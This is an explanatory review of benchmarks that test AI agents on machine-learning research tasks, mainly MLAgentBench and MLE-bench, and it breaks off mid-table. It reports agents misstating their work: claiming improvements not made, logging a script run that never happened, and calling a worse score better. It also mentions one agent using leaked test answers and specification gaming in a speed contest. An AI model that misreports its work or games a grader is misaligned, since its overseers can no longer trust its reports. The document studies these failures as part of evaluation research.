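# Scope and Design of Benchmarks for AI Research-Engineering Agents

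## What is a research-engineering benchmark, and what is it for?

A research-engineering benchmark is a set of machine-learning problems that tests how well an AI system does the practical work of machine-learning research: writing code, running experiments, finding out why they failed and improving on the result. The system being tested is an agent, a language model that works in a loop. The model issues a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and the model issues the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of time. Most older tests of language models resembled exams, in which the model gave a single reply to each question and received a mark. In a research-engineering benchmark, the agent may take dozens of steps, and the mark usually depends on something it has built.

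### One task, from the instructions to the score

MLAgentBench, released by a group at Stanford University in October 2023, is one of the earliest of these benchmarks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) includes the complete log of one run, which is short enough to follow from beginning to end.

The task uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The agent starts with a folder containing the data and a working script that trains a small neural network to classify the photographs. The agent must improve the network's performance by more than 10 percent, train for no more than ten epochs (passes through the training data), and save the network's predictions in a file.

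The agent first ran the script unchanged and classified 52.53 percent of the test pictures correctly. This was the baseline, the score it had to beat. Next it tripled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, and accuracy fell to 9.99 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. It then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising, and got 49.34 percent. Finally it widened the two layers that detect visual patterns, from 6 and 16 filters to 32 and 64. Accuracy rose to 64.31 percent, and the agent submitted, eleven steps after it began.

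The language model in this run was Anthropic's Claude v1. It ran inside a scaffold, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. This scaffold required the model to begin every reply by reflecting on the last output, updating its research plan and checking which facts it had confirmed and which it had guessed, before giving its next action. One of the scaffold's tools passed editing instructions to a second language-model call, which rewrote the code. Because choices like these affect scores, *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from Meta and several universities, ranks "methods", each defined as a scaffold paired with a model. The effect can be very large. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that one model scored 62.7 percent on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with a scaffold that carried forward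 only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

The grader is whatever turns the agent's output into a score. For CIFAR-10, it is a program that reads the file of predictions and counts the correct ones. The public code of *MLAgentBench* keeps the grading script in a separate folder that the agent does not see, and counts a run as successful if its final result beats the average baseline by more than 10 percent. This run passed, with a result about 22 percent above the baseline measured during the run.

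Every task also needs a budget, which caps the time, computing power and money the agent may spend. Huang and colleagues limited agents using Claude v1 to fifty actions. Budgets have grown since. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives an agent one graphics processor for up to 24 hours, and limits one of its tasks to 12 hours and 10 dollars in model fees. The paper represents a task as a triple (R, T, g), where R is the starter code, T the description and g the grader, which can optionally be run under a budget B.

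Unlike the CIFAR-10 task, the tasks from Garikaparthi and colleagues include a reference solution. The researchers took published papers, removed each paper's own method from the code, and kept that method's score as a mark near the top of the scale. A baseline alone shows only that an agent has improved on it. On CIFAR-10, 64.31 percent accuracy is a success by the task's rule, but it is poor compared with the best published classifiers, which exceed 99 percent with far larger networks and much more training.

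The log shows two mistakes that did not affect the score. After the dropout experiment, the agent described a drop in accuracy as an improvement "from 52.53% to 49.34%". At the end, it edited a script to write out the predictions and recorded in its plan that it had run the script, but it had not. An earlier script had presumably already produced a usable predictions file. A grader that reads only that file cannot detect either mistake, but a supervisor reading a junior researcher's notebook would care about both.

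### Why the test data must stay hidden

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train the network on the training set, then compare versions of it on the validation set and keep the best. They use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen version will do on data that played no part in building it. If the agent can see the test set's answers, it can train on them or copy them out, and the score is no longer a valid estimate of performance on new data.

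Checking the test score repeatedly distorts results more subtly. With n test examples and true accuracy p, a measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures and an accuracy near 64 percent, that is about half a percentage point. Suppose an agent tries twenty scripts of equal quality and submits the one with the highest test score. Luck alone would raise that score by about 0.9 points, or somewhat less because similar networks tend to misclassify the same pictures. With only 500 test examples, the increase could be as much as four points.

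The run described above had this flaw, because the starter script loads the labelled test pictures and prints test accuracy after every epoch, and the agent used that number to choose among its variants. The distortion is negligible with three variants and a gain of almost twelve points, but a careful design would still have told the agent to set aside a few thousand training pictures for its comparisons. MLGym has the same flaw more explicitly, since its "validate" command returns the current test-set score as often as the agent requests it. Competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, provide the test examples without their labels, and MLAgentBench does the same for the tasks it takes from Kaggle.

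### MLAgentBench as a whole

The first version of MLAgentBench listed 15 tasks, and the published version has 13. Some use datasets common in introductory courses, such as CIFAR-10. Others are Kaggle contests, some for beginners and some that had opened two to ten months before the first version appeared. Two come from research that was active at the time. CLRS requires training a network to imitate classic algorithms, and BabyLM requires training a language model on only about ten million words. Two more tasks require the agent to make existing code run faster.

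Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) found in *MLAgentBench* that the best agent, which used Claude v3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs on average. Its success rate ranged from 100 percent on well-established datasets to 0 percent on recent Kaggle contests that may have appeared after the model's training. The model may have seen the older problems and their solutions many times in training and recalled them, or the older problems may simply be easier. Age and difficulty vary together across the 13 tasks, so the effects of the two can't be separated using these results.

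The logs from 2023 show more about how those early agents failed than the success rates do. On CIFAR-10, about 40 percent of runs with Claude v1 got stuck debugging an over-ambitious edit, and in about 20 percent the agent claimed an improvement it had not made. Another failure came from the task itself, a contest on predicting Parkinson's disease whose instructions did not mention that the metric measured error, so lower was better. The agent raised the error from 61.40 to 76.16 and reported an improvement.

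### Why developers and governments want the measurement

AI companies hope to automate AI research, and some have committed to monitoring for when they succeed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, has two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the High threshold when its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then have stricter security controls. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, indicated either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The company commits to halting further development then until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this policy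 was still its foundation, and published a companion document relating its practices to California's frontier-AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

Governments must decide, for example, what companies have to report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research. These decisions matter because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, automation could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, speed up safety research less than other research, and leave fewer people who understand what is being built. They also note that the existing data on automation consist mainly of capability benchmarks. These are cheap to run, companies already publish the results, and rising scores are a leading indicator, appearing before changes in the workplace.

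Chan and colleagues are cautious about relying on benchmark scores as an indicator, because real research has more ambiguous aims, longer timescales and messier feedback than a benchmark task. Scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. For example, apart from the superhuman agent, OpenAI's thresholds concern the productivity of a company's staff or the pace of its progress, and no score on a set of tasks measures either directly. Using a score to judge whether a threshold has been reached therefore requires an argument that the tasks resemble real research.

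### Construct validity

That argument must establish what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea arose with tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by splitting a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In the CIFAR-10 example, the phenomenon is skill at machine-learning experimentation, the task is to improve one classifier, and the metric is accuracy on the test pictures.

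Either link can fail. The task may cover only a small part of the phenomenon, as with the agent above, which did not choose the question, the data or the measure of success, and tried three adjustments that any textbook lists. The metric may also reward or punish something else, as it did when the Parkinson's instructions left out which direction was better. In its criteria for reviewing new benchmarks, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) requires that a benchmark measure the claimed research capability and "not an incidental proxy or an evaluator quirk". Evidence for validity might show that the tasks cover all the important parts of the work, that the scores predict how agents do on real projects, or that the scores agree with other tests of research ability but not with tests of unrelated skills.

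Benchmark designers often skip this step. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. In 12.3 percent, the designers had taken all their test items from readily available datasets. This habit matters for research-engineering benchmarks because Kaggle is the richest source for a designer who wants many tasks quickly. It offers hundreds of finished problems, each with data, a metric and a table of human results. The main question about the whole family of benchmarks is whether those problems measure the ability to do research.

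### Six levels of research ability

To judge whether a test measures research ability, we need to say what that ability includes. Nathani and colleagues proposed a six-level scale in February 2025. The examples below illustrate each level with image classification. Two of them use residual networks, a 2015 design whose shortcut connections made very deep networks trainable. "State of the art" means the best published result.

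| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Reproduction | Reproduce a published paper, with or without its code | Retrain a published classifier and obtain the accuracy its authors reported |
| 1: Baseline improvement | Improve working code that is not the state of the art | Raise the CIFAR-10 script from 52.53 to 64.31 percent |
| 2: State of the art | Match the best known result using only the task description and earlier literature | Equal the accuracy of residual networks with nothing but papers from before 2015 |
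| 3: Novel contribution | Invent a method that sets records on several benchmarks and merits publication at a top conference | Devise a new training technique that beats the best results on several image collections |
| 4: Groundbreaking contribution | Identify the key question as well as the answer, in work worthy of a best-paper award | Notice that very deep networks train worse than shallower ones, and find the remedy |
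| 5: Long-term agenda | Choose questions and keep making discoveries for weeks, months or years, at the level of a Nobel or Turing prize | The decades of work on neural networks that won Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio the Turing Award |

Nathani and colleagues place their benchmark, MLGym, at Level 1, where most of MLAgentBench also belongs. The scale helps identify what a benchmark leaves out, but it does not rank tasks by difficulty. PaperBench is at Level 0 because its tasks are to replicate papers from scratch, yet in a comparison by Garikaparthi and colleagues, it takes 12 hours and costs about $466, while MLGym takes half an hour and costs about $1.

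The method of checking also changes at higher levels. A program can verify Levels 1 and 2 by comparing numbers. From Level 3, the definition depends on what a conference would accept, and conferences decide inconsistently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second round.

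### From 2023 to 2026

Benchmarks have become more varied since MLAgentBench, which had 13 tasks. In 2024, MLE-bench assembled 75 Kaggle competitions, RE-Bench gave agents and human experts seven hand-built problems under the same time limits, and CORE-Bench had agents reproduce published studies from their code and data. PaperBench and MLGym followed in 2025, and some of MLGym's tasks call for new algorithms. Among the benchmarks of 2026, ResearchGym withholds the central method of a recent paper, PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed time to improve a small language model by further training, and MLS-Bench requires agents to improve the methods behind known machine-learning systems. Kirgis and colleagues class most of this work as verifiable tasks, where success is judged by a measure fixed in advance. In August 2026 they added a design without such a measure, in which an agent gets six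 days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors then review the result.

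## What do Kaggle-style benchmarks ask of an agent, and how well do agents do?

A benchmark that reuses a Kaggle competition keeps its question, data and metric, so the agent only has to build the best predictor it can. Most developers who report results on such tasks use MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024. Two years of scores show how fast agents have improved, and some of the experiments behind those scores show why.

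### From 5,673 competitions to 75

*MLE-bench* draws its 75 tasks from a list of 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. It excludes those organised by Kaggle's users, which the site vets less strictly, and the remaining 586 were reviewed by hand. A competition qualified if winning a medal required skills that machine-learning engineers use today, the description was complete enough to work from, and the grading could be reproduced. *MLE-bench* avoids datasets that are popular outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, because they are more likely to be in models' training data. At least two engineers screened each of the final 75 competitions, whose original prizes totalled about $1.9 million.

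Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition closes. For most competitions, MLE-bench therefore makes a new test set from the public training data, usually by holding back a tenth of it. The dog-breed competition, for example, came with 10,222 labelled photographs and 10,357 unlabelled ones. In MLE-bench, an agent trains on about 9,200 of the labelled photographs and predicts the breeds in the remaining 1,000 or so.

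Scores on the new test set must be comparable with people's scores on the old one. The team graded each competition's example submission on both sets to see whether the results were similar. The comparison is less reliable when there is little data to split. The Vesuvius Challenge, in which contestants look for ink on ancient scrolls, had three training samples, and one of them became the entire test set.

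A run in MLE-bench lasts up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). The agent receives the description and the data but, unlike in MLAgentBench, no working script to start from. It must produce a CSV file of predictions. A checking tool reports whether the file has the right format but gives no score, whereas Kaggle often lets people make up to five scored submissions a day. The agent can estimate how well it is doing only by testing on training data it has set aside, and agents have missed medals because of errors in these estimates. The rules forbid looking up other people's solutions or filling in predictions from the agent's own knowledge instead of training a model.

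The team also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need today to write a sensible solution, excluding training time. Twenty-two competitions are low in complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours).

### What wins a medal

The grading program compares the agent's score with the competition's final human leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal thresholds, which depend on how many teams took part.

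| Teams | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, ranks 1 to 13 earn gold (10 places plus 0.2 percent of the field), ranks 14 to 75 earn silver (the rest of the top 5 percent), and ranks 76 to 150 earn bronze (the rest of the top 10 percent). An agent in 151st place gets no medal, although it has beaten almost 90 percent of the field. In a competition with 90 teams, 36th place is enough for bronze.

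The main score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour, normally averaged over three runs of all 75 competitions. Because medals depend on score thresholds, a tiny difference can decide whether an attempt wins one. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that 150 teams share a perfect score of 1 in a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, so a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal.

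Medals are a demanding standard, since only nine people had each won them in 75 different competitions when OpenAI's team counted. But the comparison with people is imprecise because each side has an advantage. Human contestants often had weeks or months, while agents have software and pretrained models that did not exist when many of the contests ran.

### The mix of tasks

The 22 low-complexity competitions also serve as a cheaper version of the benchmark, called MLE-bench Lite. Almost half of them are about images.

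| Data | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10 | Name a dog's breed; detect melanoma; clean up scanned documents |
| Text | 6 | Flag toxic comments; identify the author of a horror story; convert written English or Russian to its spoken form |
| Tables of numbers and categories | 4 | Predict New York taxi fares; predict the properties of transparent conductors |
| Audio | 2 | Recognise birds in field recordings; detect the calls of right whales |

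Eight of the ten image tasks are plain classification, like the CIFAR-10 example. The datasets range from about 2 megabytes for the horror stories to 116 gigabytes for melanoma. The tasks in the medium and high groups are more varied and include outlining structures in kidney tissue, recommending clothes to shoppers, locating objects around self-driving cars and predicting how fast mRNA vaccines degrade.

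All of these tasks end in a file of predictions. *DSBench* (2024) also includes data-analysis tasks, in which the agent answers questions about data. These make up most of the benchmark, 466 tasks, and come from ModelOff, a financial-modelling contest. They involve long instructions, large files and several linked tables. The best agent tested in September 2024 solved 34.12 percent of them. Another 74 tasks come from Kaggle and require predictive models, as in MLE-bench. OpenAI's engineers adapted each of MLE-bench's 75 tasks by hand, but the DSBench team generated its Kaggle tasks automatically from a template and so had to leave out contests with unusual data formats.

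### AIDE and the first scores

The best scaffold in OpenAI's first tests was AIDE, which Weco AI designed for Kaggle problems. AIDE treats the work as a search through possible programs, as do most of the scaffolds that have since outperformed it.

AIDE first prompts the language model for several independent drafts. Each contains a short plan and a complete script that trains a predictor, measures its performance and writes the submission file. AIDE runs the scripts, and if one crashes, it sends the error message back to the model for repair. Otherwise, it picks the script with the best validation score and prompts the model for exactly one measurable change, such as a new input feature or a different training schedule. Each new script branches from the one it came from, so the attempts form a tree. Every prompt includes a running summary of earlier designs and results. When time runs out,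 the algorithm in *AIDE* (2025) returns the script with the best validation score in the tree.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, AIDE won medals in 8.7 percent of attempts, compared with 4.4 percent for OpenHands and 0.8 percent for the scaffold from MLAgentBench. The latter two, both general-purpose scaffolds, tended to finish early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full day, while AIDE kept prompting the model for another improvement.

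The top result in October 2024 came from AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, which won medals in 16.9 percent of attempts. Its medal rate was 34.3 percent on low-complexity competitions, 8.8 percent on medium ones and 10.0 percent on high ones. It beat the median human team in 29.4 percent of attempts and failed to submit a valid file in about 17 percent. Extra attempts helped more than extra time. With eight attempts at each competition instead of one, o1-preview's chance of winning at least one medal rose to 34.1 percent, while giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its score only from 8.7 to 11.8 percent.

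### From 17 percent to more than 70

OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard for MLE-bench, and outside developers soon added many entries. The best score rose from 31.6 percent in May 2025 (AIRA-dojo, using OpenAI's o3) to 48.4 percent in November (Thesis, using GPT-5-Codex) and 61.3 percent in early 2026 (PiEvolve and MLEvolve, both using mainly or only Google's Gemini 3 Pro).

A much higher score, 77.8 percent, appeared in February 2026 from Disarray, an agent that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leaderboard marks this entry for known leakage because its developers acknowledged that the agent used test answers revealed in some of the task files. The better estimate of what agents could do at the time is therefore 61.3 percent.

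Scores without known leakage have since passed 70 percent:

- *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reported 70.2 percent in August with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, a small and inexpensive model. The best entry on the official leaderboard then stood at 64.4 percent.
- Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, published the same month, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, as a baseline for their own system. With Claude Opus 4.8, it won medals in 55 of the 75 competitions, or 73.3 percent.
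- Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, reported 70.7 percent in November with two Gemini models, equal to an earlier agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7. With 48 hours for each competition instead of 24, their agent reached 76.0 percent.

The order of these results means little. A score of 70.7 percent is 53 medals, while Claude Code won 55 and ScienceFlow's three runs won 54, 53 and 51. Chen and colleagues ran their agent only once at each time limit, and Li and colleagues ran Claude Code only once. Claude Code also ran under different conditions, with up to eight experiments at a time and 36 hours instead of 24 on five of the competitions.

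Developers' own reports are harder to place on this timeline. In its system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI used a subset of 30 competitions, with five of low difficulty, 20 of medium and five of high. Scores on that subset are not comparable with the leaderboard's because the mix of difficulty is different.

The table shows where the gains came from by giving the percentage of attempts that won a medal at each level of complexity. The first row gives the leaderboard's figures for the agent that scored 16.9 percent in OpenAI's paper.

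| Date | Agent and model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
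| August 2026 | ScienceFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 |
| August 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 53.3 | 73.3 |

Scores on the low group have barely changed since the start of 2026, and several agents have scored exactly 80.3 percent on it. Almost all recent progress has been in the medium group. Agents still fail to win a medal in about half of the hardest competitions, but no longer because they lack a valid submission. Chen and colleagues' agent made a valid submission in every competition and beat the median human team in 84 percent of them.

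### How much is the scaffold, and how much the model?

Nearly every new entry changed several things at once, so readers cannot tell from the leaderboard alone why scores rose. Comparing entries that share one element helps a little. Famou-Agent rose from 43.6 percent in October 2025 to 59.6 percent in December after its developers revised the scaffold but kept the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing the model with Gemini 3 Pro then added about five points.

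A more careful comparison comes from researchers at Meta, who built AIRA-dojo in 2025 and a successor, AIRA2, in 2026. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested both on the 30 competitions from the GPT-5 system card, with 24 hours for each. They reported these medal rates in March:

| Agent | Model | GPUs | Attempts with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 25.8% |
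| AIRA2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 41.1% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 57.8% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 72.2% |

The new scaffold accounts for 15 of the 46 points between the first row and the last, the extra hardware for 17 and the newer model for 14. These shares are rough, because the standard errors for AIRA2 are about five points and the shares might differ if the changes were made in another order. But no single factor dominates, and upgrading the model by one version added about as much as redesigning the scaffold.

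How much extra GPUs help also depends on the scaffold. AIRA2 keeps a shared pool of solutions, and whenever a GPU becomes free, it picks a good one for a worker to improve, or occasionally two to combine. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed the pool and made the eight workers start from scratch each time, the medal rate fell from 57.8 to 45.9 percent, not far above the rate with one GPU. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, a second GPU made no clear difference to GPT-4o with AIDE, and the team found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

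### Search, and the choice of what to submit

The scaffold does two separate jobs. It decides what to try next, and it decides which of the attempts to submit.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied two parts of AIDE separately, mainly using the open model DeepSeek R1. These were its search policy, the rule that picks which script to work on, and its operators, the requests to draft, debug or improve a script. AIDE's policy is greedy, meaning it always works on the best script so far. The researchers also tried two policies that sometimes explore less promising branches, Monte Carlo tree search (used in game-playing programs) and an evolutionary method. With AIDE's original operators, neither helped much.

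The operators turned out to be the bottleneck, so Toledo and colleagues rewrote them to request simple solutions at first and more elaborate ones later. When the model drafted or improved a script, they showed it only the other attempts that branched from the same point, which encouraged it to try something different. When it debugged, they showed it the full history of earlier fixes so that it would not undo and redo the same change. The best combination of operators and search policy raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. Running plain AIDE in their own software environment, on a more powerful GPU than OpenAI's, had already added more than ten points to the published result, so comparing scores across laboratories can be misleading.

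The second job, choosing which script to submit, proved just as important. Agents choose by validation score, but the script with the best validation score often doesn't have the best test score. Toledo and colleagues calculated that choosing the script with the best test score from the same search would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, because agents had sometimes written a medal-winning script but submitted a different one.

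For the same reason, the score that Li and colleagues report for Praxist itself, 80.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is not comparable to the others. For each competition, they report the attempt with the highest official score among those that passed their integrity checks, but an agent working under the normal rules cannot use official scores to choose an attempt.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted its solutions to quirks of the validation data. Later work on AIRA2 points to a simpler cause, which is that each script in AIDE and AIRA-dojo splits the data and measures its own performance. Two scripts may therefore report scores from different splits, some easier than others. As with the repeated test scores on CIFAR-10, the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Among 100 equally good scripts whose scores have a standard error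 of one point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high, enough to beat a script that is two points better but had average luck. Bugs do more damage than noise, and in one case a fault in the evaluation code produced a perfect validation score that no correct solution could then beat.

To test this explanation, Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once for all attempts: 80 percent for training, 10 percent for guiding the search and 10 percent for choosing the final answer. A separate program scored the attempts, and the agent saw the results but not the labels. The medal rate rose from 57.8 percent after 24 hours to 61.1 percent after 72, compared with a rise from 46.5 to only 47.5 percent when the agent's scripts computed their own scores. Submissions also kept improving when they were chosen with the same data that guided the search, and they were almost as good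 as those chosen with data the search had never used. Overfitting to the search data should have made them worse over time. Most of the apparent overfitting was therefore noise in the measurements, although the researchers do not rule out that real overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### Strong scaffolds for cheap models

Scaffolds can make up for much of a model's weakness. Chen and colleagues compared three agents on MLE-bench Lite, using the same Gemini models and tools. The simplest chose each code change based on what it had already tried. The second also searched the web for methods before starting. The third, their own, listed what might be limiting performance, matched each suspected problem with possible remedies, and tested the remedies one at a time. Within five evaluated solutions, the agents had won medals in 30.3, 36.4 and 66.7 percent of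 attempts, respectively.

ScienceFlow gets its results from an inexpensive model by saving the whole working folder at intervals, so the agent can return to an earlier state when an approach fails. Without the component that decides when to go back and where to resume, its score on the Lite set fell from 80.3 to 66.7 percent. A scaffold can also let an agent use experience from other tasks. ML-Master 2.0, described in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), built up a store of lessons on 407 other Kaggle competitions before it attempted the 75 in the benchmark.

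Specialised scaffolds seem to matter less with the strongest models. In 2024, general-purpose scaffolds came last, well behind AIDE. By August 2026, Claude Code, which Anthropic did not design for Kaggle, had matched or beaten nearly every specialised agent, helped by generous hardware. That run cost the equivalent of $38,370 in model fees, or about $510 per competition.

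## Does success in data-science competitions show an ability to do research?

By August 2026, agents were winning medals in more than 70 percent of MLE-bench's competitions, and some developers treat such results as evidence of research ability. *The FM Agent* (2025), for example, inferred from one agent's medals that it could "exceed the capabilities of the majority of human machine learning researchers" in specific, complex tasks. But many of the contestants on a Kaggle leaderboard do not do research. A medal is evidence of research ability only to the extent that winning one takes the skills that research does.

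### What competitions share with research

Competitions use real problems, set by organisations that offered prizes because they wanted answers, for example about how fast mRNA vaccines degrade. An agent's score can be compared with those of thousands of human contestants, far more than a laboratory could afford to hire. A program grades the entries, so scores do not depend on a reviewer's taste. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues for the format because it is rigorous, but a rigorous test can still lack construct validity.

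Competition work also overlaps with researchers' daily work. According to *MLE-bench*, its competitions test many core skills of AI research, including preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and working out why a model performs badly. The more of their time researchers spend on these tasks, the stronger a competition score should be as evidence of research ability.

### Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers

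*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers and engineers, conducted by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The interviewees described their work as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were vital, although these seemed to take little time. All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time.

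Owen then asked what would change if an agent could do two kinds of engineering work. An example of the first was to give a language model "sparse attention", in which each word is compared with only some of the others, and then retrain and test it. An example of the second was to fix a bug caused by operations on a graphics processor running in the wrong order. Six of the eight predicted that automating one or both kinds of work would have a substantial effect, such as replacing at least half of their working hours. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. The other two thought that research depends on harder, more open-ended work. One of these two expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and said that finding bugs that produce wrong results without an error message would be a more useful skill.

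Neither task came from Kaggle. Owen preferred them partly because competitions are "further removed from the real work of AI researchers". The interviews therefore give good reason to test engineering skills, but they support using Kaggle tasks only where those tasks require the same skills.

Research also speeds up less than the tasks an agent automates. If coding and debugging take up 60 percent of a project and an agent makes them instantaneous, the other 40 percent still takes as long as before, so the project finishes at most 2.5 times as fast. The gain is smaller if experiments have to wait for computing power, which three of the eight expected to be an obstacle.

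In 2024, most of the group thought that AI would mainly assist them over the next five years. Only two expected agents to implement and run experiments from a plain-language description by 2029. Progress has been closer to what those two expected. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This description fits the prediction, made by all eight, that automation would begin with implementation.

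The effect on the pace of research is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) placed the company's new models below its High threshold for self-improvement. That threshold concerns how much the whole staff gains, while the announcement two months later was about which tasks a system can complete.

### The competition supplies the question, the data and the metric

The *MLE-bench* paper itself raises this objection. Its competitions have clear problem statements, clean and well-documented datasets and a clear metric. Real AI research may lack even a clear problem statement, and researchers have to work out the data and the metric themselves. *MLZero* (2025) adds that MLE-bench's scripts organise the data before the agent sees it, which may make agents look more capable than they are with raw files. One of Owen's interviewees similarly noticed that none of the tasks Epoch showed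 them involved creating a dataset.

Competitions still leave the choice of approach open. Andrey Lukyanenko's team came 93rd of more than 6,000 in a three-month Kaggle contest on predicting the geology along a well. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko writes that agents wrote essentially all of the code, while the human decided what to try and what to do next. In MLE-bench, the agent has to make those decisions as well as write the code.

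Not all research begins with a search for a question. When Owen asked for tasks that would be hard to automate, one researcher suggested telling an agent to raise a model's score from 75 to 80 percent and leaving it to work out how. A Kaggle contest has much the same form. A medal can therefore show something about research ability, but only for research in which somebody else has already set the goal and decided how to measure it.

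### Good solutions already exist

Many winners of the contests in MLE-bench have published their methods, and a model may have learned them in training. Even a model that has not learned them has newer tools than the original contestants had, as the *MLE-bench* paper acknowledges, and more powerful machines, as *MLZero* points out.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that isolating an agent's research capability will require private benchmarks. They also suggest the opposite approach of letting agents read all the winning solutions and asking them to do better. Human researchers build on earlier work in this way, and their results are no less original for it. MLE-bench sets its pass mark too low for this kind of test, because an agent can win a medal with a score well below the best known one. A competent combination of familiar methods may therefore be enough.

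In one contest, entrants compete to train a classifier in the shortest time on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in MLAgentBench, and the pass mark is the existing record. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best known solution, which took 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable reduced the time to 1.828 seconds with a new way of downsampling (reducing the resolution of the data). People had to audit the result because other apparent gains came from exploiting the rules. Although the contest fixed the question, dataset and metric, an agent could not succeed by reproducing what was already known.

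### The agent submits predictions instead of a method

Research normally produces a method or a finding that other people can use. In MLE-bench, only the predictions count towards a medal. The agent does not have to show that its method works on a second dataset, find out which part caused the improvement, or explain the result. A winning program might contain a useful discovery, but it does not need one to earn a medal.

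### Tuning and ensembling can win

Contestants often gain their last fraction of a point by ensembling, or combining the predictions of many models so that their errors partly cancel. The winning entry in a March 2026 Kaggle contest on predicting which telephone customers would leave was a four-level stack of 150 models, chosen from 850 candidates. The models at each level of a stack learn from the predictions of those below. The winner, writing for NVIDIA, says that language-model agents, under human guidance, made experiments on this scale possible. Building such a stack takes skill, but it does not require a new idea about machine learning.

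Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, measured how original such solutions are. They ran AIDE with GPT-5 eight times on each of ten MLE-bench competitions, limiting each run to eight hours and ten completed attempts. For each attempt, a program found the most similar human solutions among the hundreds or thousands published for that competition, and GPT-5 rated from 0 to 4 how much the agent's approach differed from them.

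| Solutions | Average novelty (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Human silver medallists | 0.52 |
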